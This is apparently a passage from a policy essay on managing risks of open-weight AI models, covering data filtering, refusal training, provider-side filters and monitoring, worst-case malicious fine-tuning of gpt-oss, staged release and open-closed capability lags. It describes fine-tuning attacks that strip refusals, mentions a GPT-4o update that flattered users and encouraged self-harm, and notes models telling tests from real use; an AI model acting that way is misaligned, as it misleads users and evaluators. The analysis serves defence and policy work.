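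Ordinary knowledge can also help an attacker teach a model what the filter removed. Someone who has studied biology learns virology faster, and the same is probably true of a model. In the one-weight example, an extreme case, the model already had everything except the final step. Filters can remove the documents that state a dangerous fact, but a useful model will keep much of the background that makes the fact easy to learn. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that researchers don't yet know which training content produces which capabilities.

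Computer security is probably a harder case than biology. Attackers and defenders can often use the same description of a software flaw, whether to exploit it or to repair it. Testing one's own system also takes many of the skills needed to break into someone else's. The filtering experiments described here removed biology, medicine, viral proteins and Spanish, and none of them measured how much defensive skill a model would lose along with offensive skill. Dombrowski and colleagues tested 516 questions about cyberattacks, but only to measure whether a model complies. I would be cautious about applying the encouraging results from biology to security.

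Where hazardous and useful knowledge can't be separated, a developer could offer two models. Rathi and Radford suggest a filtered model for the public and a complete one for trusted users, and Shilov and colleagues point out that masking produces both in one training run, the complete model before the hazardous knowledge is deleted and the filtered one after. This suits a provider that controls access, but the developer of an open-weight model can release only the filtered version, because anyone who downloads the complete one gets the hazardous knowledge.

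### Why filtering suits knowledge better than dispositions

Filtering has worked less well against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-weight models from another research group, which had filtered toxic and harmful text out of one model's training data. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning and much easier to mislead with a prompt full of examples of bad behavior.

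O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise knowledge and general dispositions depend on the training data in different ways. A technical fact appears in few documents, and a model that has never seen it can't easily work it out. Rudeness doesn't require special facts, since a model that can write a complaint already has the vocabulary for an insult. Similarly, a model that follows ordinary instructions needs only a small change to follow harmful ones. They present this as a hypothesis and tested only two small models, but the hypothesis fits both sets of results.

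Filtering the training data does not teach a model to refuse, so a developer still has to train it to do so. Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering makes this harder by training models to decline medical questions while still answering others. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and rarely refused harmless requests. But the model trained with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

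Their explanation is that the token-filtered model only has to distinguish familiar material from unfamiliar. This also limits what it can do. Filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily train one to discuss neurology but refuse to discuss infectious disease.

If a school's chatbot had no knowledge of dangerous biology, losing its refusals would matter much less when a student asked about pathogens. But without refusals, it could still help the student write a threatening message to a classmate.

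## What can controls outside the weights do?

Even if the school's chatbot no longer refused any requests, a separate program that read its replies could still block the threatening message. Fine-tuning the chatbot doesn't change that program, so this protection can work whether or not refusal and utility share weights, as long as someone keeps the program between the model and its users.

### When the provider runs the model

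A provider that keeps the weights on its own machines handles every request and every answer. As *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* explains, this lets the provider check who its customers are, monitor them for misuse and enforce its usage policies. It can also use one classifier to filter requests before they reach the model and another to filter answers before they reach the user. Monitoring an account across many requests can reveal a pattern that no single request would. The provider can then limit how fast the account can send requests, or close it.

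Filters have to find a few harmful requests among many harmless ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it would block 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the requests it blocked would be harmless.

Access rules can reduce this problem, for example by applying a looser filter to security professionals whose identity the provider has checked. They also help with a kind of overlap that no change to the weights could remove. An engineer testing her employer's network and a criminal planning to break into it may send the model exactly the same question. An access rule can still treat them differently because it uses information about the customer that isn't in the request.

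A provider can also correct a mistake by going back to an earlier version of a model, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. External controls fail too, so providers generally combine several in the hope that one will catch what another misses.

### When the provider runs the fine-tuning

In a fine-tuning service, the customer supplies the data, but the provider can act before, during and after training. Before training, it can screen the dataset and remove harmful examples. Screening doesn't remove harmless data that weakens refusal, and it will miss some of the harmful data. If 2,000 of a customer's 10,000 examples are harmful and the screen catches 90% of them, 200 remain among 8,200, or about 2.4%. In TamperBench, a short attack with 2% harmful data did real damage to two undefended models.

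At that level, however, constraints on training have a better chance of working. The Booster defense worked on one of those two models, but much less well on the other. Screening complements such constraints by reducing the amount of harmful data they have to withstand. The Booster experiments didn't include screening, so they don't show how well the combination works.

The provider can test the fine-tuned model before the customer uses it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends new tests after any material change to a model's training data or post-training, and the same principle makes sense for a customer's fine-tuning job. If the model refuses all of 300 harmful requests, that is good evidence that it would answer fewer than 1% of similar ones. The result is weaker evidence about other kinds of request. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly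 distinguish between tests and real use.

If the model fails, the provider can repair it or refuse to deploy it. If a customer has damaged the model's refusals and it passes anyway, it still runs on the provider's machines, where the filters and account monitoring apply.

European law doesn't clearly require such tests. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification is significant. Removing refusal takes so little computing power that it falls below the threshold for a significant modification. Whether a provider re-tests small fine-tuning jobs therefore depends largely on its own policy.

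### After the download

Someone who downloads the weights can run them without the filter. Their requests never reach the developer's machines, and they have no account for the developer to monitor or close. Releasing a filter with the model is still worthwhile, because a school that wants one can leave it on. According to the framework, such add-ons should prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated misuse, but anyone with the weights can disable them.

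The developer also can't recall the model. When *Open Technical Problems* went to press, people were downloading OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b from the model-sharing site Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI could ask the site to remove the file, but people would still have the copies they had already downloaded. A corrected version would help only those who chose to install it. By contrast, OpenAI could replace the faulty version of GPT-4o for everyone.

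People who want an unprotected model do not always have to make one. *Open Technical Problems* reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. The cost of hardware limits who can run or change the largest models, so the framework predicts that the risk at the frontier will come mainly from well-resourced actors. That limit is weaker for smaller models, which people can run on ordinary computers with free software.

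Sites that host models can check who uploads a model and remove versions built for abuse. However, Gomes reports that Hugging Face alone had more than two million public models by 2025, and according to the framework, restrictions on use often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy. Developers can also put a hidden fingerprint in the weights to help trace copies, although a determined person can remove it.

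A developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can't withdraw them once they are published. When the evidence is unclear, this is a reason to wait, because waiting keeps both options open. But waiting also disadvantages people who would have used the model in the meantime, so the fact that publication is irreversible doesn't determine how long a developer should wait.

### Testing the worst version

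Attackers can change a released model, so its developer needs to know what it could do after they change it. Developers of earlier open models mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which is little help in predicting what a changed version could do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI instead attacked gpt-oss-120b before releasing it.

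They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They took the role of that attacker and first made a version of gpt-oss that no longer refused. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity, and compared them with three open-weight models and o3, a closed OpenAI model.

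OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A modified gpt-oss that stayed below o3 would therefore also be below "High".

Training gpt-oss to comply cut its refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly 0% and preserved its general abilities. On one biology test with free-form answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while a version trained for biology scored above human experts. Testing only the released model would not have revealed this ability.

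The biology version remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. The cybersecurity version also did worse than o3.

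Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available in open models, but would not advance them substantially. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

The study measured the right thing, and its large attack budget makes the result more convincing. It probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers didn't give the rival open models the same malicious training. But it could establish only what OpenAI's own methods achieved in 2025. The weights will still be available when attackers have better methods, and nobody will be able to make the release decision again.

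Another weakness of comparing each new model with those already available is that small increases in risk can add up, as the framework warns, citing Bengio and colleagues. If every release could exceed the best existing open model by 3% on some measure of dangerous capability, ten releases in a row that did so would raise the level by 34%, though none would look like a substantial advance. A developer therefore needs a fixed limit as well as a comparison with its competitors.

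The framework calls worst-case testing necessary before any open-weight release. It also recommends that the tests cover other kinds of modification besides fine-tuning, and that outside auditors have full access to the weights.

### Releasing in stages, or not at all

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can offer the model to a few vetted researchers, then to approved users, then to the public through a hosted service. Each stage is reversible and may reveal a problem that the developer's own tests missed.

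The framework sorts models into three zones. If the risk remains broadly acceptable even after someone has stripped a model's safeguards, the model is in the green zone and its developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release. The framework also sets lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones with the same capabilities, because many more people can modify them and nobody can supervise their use.

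The framework's main example of a staged release is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.AI. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, citing its potential for misuse. It then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI wrote the framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, so this is partly a developer's account of its own conduct.

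GLM-5.3 also shows that a staged release can leave dangerous abilities in the published model. When programmers repair a security flaw in a browser, the repair is often public before the update reaches users, and anyone who studies it may be able to work out the flaw. In October 2026, Ament, Edelman and colleagues reported in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn such repairs into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. Staging may have given Z.AI's partners time to prepare, but to keep this ability from attackers, Z.AI would have had to remove it or withhold the weights.

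### How long does withholding a model help?

Keeping a model closed delays attackers only until someone else releases an equally capable open model, so the delay is short if open models are just slightly behind closed ones. Several groups have estimated this lag by matching each open model with the first closed model that performed equally well.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index of overall capability to measure how far open models trail closed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4. By December 3, with no better open model available, it was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind. These figures count from the closed model's public release, and the laboratories may have reached the same level earlier in private.

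The lag appears to be longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), a comparison by the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 performed like the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), had estimated a lag of four to seven months for two earlier open models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

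In at least one comparison, however, an open model lagged less behind closed models in cybersecurity than in overall capability. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, matched the open model GLM-5.2 with a closed model from December 2025 in overall capability, but with one from February 2026 in cybersecurity.

The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can't easily prepare a model for questions they have never seen, so public benchmarks may understate the lag. A planner could reasonably expect a delay of three to ten months, but shouldn't count on the upper end.

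These estimates measure how far all open models are behind. A single developer that withheld its own model would delay attackers much less than all developers would by withholding theirs. If the developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro had kept the weights private, Ergo would still have been available. On Raschka's figures, the lag on December 3 would then have been at most 177 days instead of 93, so withholding Kimi would have added at most 84 days, and less if another open model ranked between the two.

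The lag also limits how long a safety evaluation stays relevant. A modified gpt-oss performed no better than o3, which was reassuring in August 2025. Even with a ten-month lag, today's best open models would be well past the general capability of the closed models of that time, one of which OpenAI was already treating as High in biology. General capability doesn't establish that an open model can now help a novice make a pathogen, but the gpt-oss study is no longer much reason to think that none can. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with.

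### Using the time

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. How much it helps them depends on the threat. If the danger begins when a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, a three-month lag delays that danger once, by three months. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders both keep improving. Defenders with access to the best closed models can look for and fix flaws before attackers have an equally capable open model, and they get a similar head start with each new generation.

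Suppose defenders need D months to prepare for a capability, and open models acquire it L months after closed ones. If D is larger than L, the defenders are exposed for

D − L

months. With a preparation time of nine months and a lag of six, they are exposed for three. Preparing a month faster helps exactly as much as extending the lag by a month, and defenders can often do it without persuading every developer in the world to wait. Browser makers, for instance, could deliver repairs to users sooner after publishing them.

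A biological attack requires physical materials as well as advice, so controls can also apply to the materials. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and refuse suspicious orders. This check works whether the customer used a closed model, an open one or a textbook, and nobody can remove it by fine-tuning. The framework gives mandatory checks of this kind as an example of how to make a society more resilient. The checks won't stop someone who can obtain the material another way, and a purely digital attack has no equivalent supplier.

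The framework also makes its risk thresholds depend on this resilience, so whether a model is acceptable to release could depend on how good DNA screening is. That is sensible, but it makes the decision harder, because an open model is available in every country at once and the developer has to consider the least prepared. A few months may be enough to repair known software flaws, but passing a screening law usually takes longer.

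### Should governments restrict release?

AISI acknowledges that open weights have benefits, but warns that publishing a model with dangerous capabilities creates a lasting and irreversible risk of misuse. If one release could contribute to a catastrophe, evidence of harm would come too late to correct the mistake.

Bengio and colleagues describe the difficulty as an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments may commit themselves to measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. According to the framework, Bengio and colleagues also say that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk. Few evaluations systematically compare an open model with what people could already do using other tools, so both sides of the argument have little of the evidence that would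 matter most.

Some benefits of open models would be hard to get through a hosted service. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Users of an open model can also keep their data private, and no company can change or withdraw the model they depend on. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

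Gomes argues that restrictions can make matters worse if people have no supervised alternative. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centers, and 30 of those offer the processors that AI needs. For much of the world, downloading a model is therefore one of the few ways to use advanced AI without depending on a foreign company. If governments block downloads, he expects people to turn to informal channels and to providers in places with less oversight. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips within eight months, and a survey in which 69% of organizations knew or suspected that their employees were using prohibited AI tools.

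This evidence shows that people get around restrictions on chips and software, but it doesn't measure what happens when a developer declines to publish a model. People can smuggle existing chips, but unless someone steals the unreleased weights, users outside the company can only turn to the next best open model. The displacement argument is therefore strongest against banning models that are already public or against one country acting alone, and weaker against holding back a new model that is well ahead of every open one.

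Gomes also argues that restricting downloads doesn't address the real weakness, because fine-tuning removes refusal from hosted models too. It does, but a hosted provider still has its filters and can delete the damaged model, so the same fine-tuning run does more harm when the attacker keeps the fine-tuned model.

As an alternative, he proposes controls in the hardware. New AI chips would keep a tamper-resistant record of large training runs, and the most capable models would run only on approved machines. He acknowledges that older chips without these features would remain in use for years, and the plan needs a few manufacturers to cooperate. The bigger problem for protecting refusal is that his first rule would record only training runs above a set amount of computing, while he stresses elsewhere that removing refusal takes a negligible amount. To detect such removal, the chips would also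 have to monitor small jobs, including those on people's own computers, which would make the civil liberties concerns he raises much more serious.
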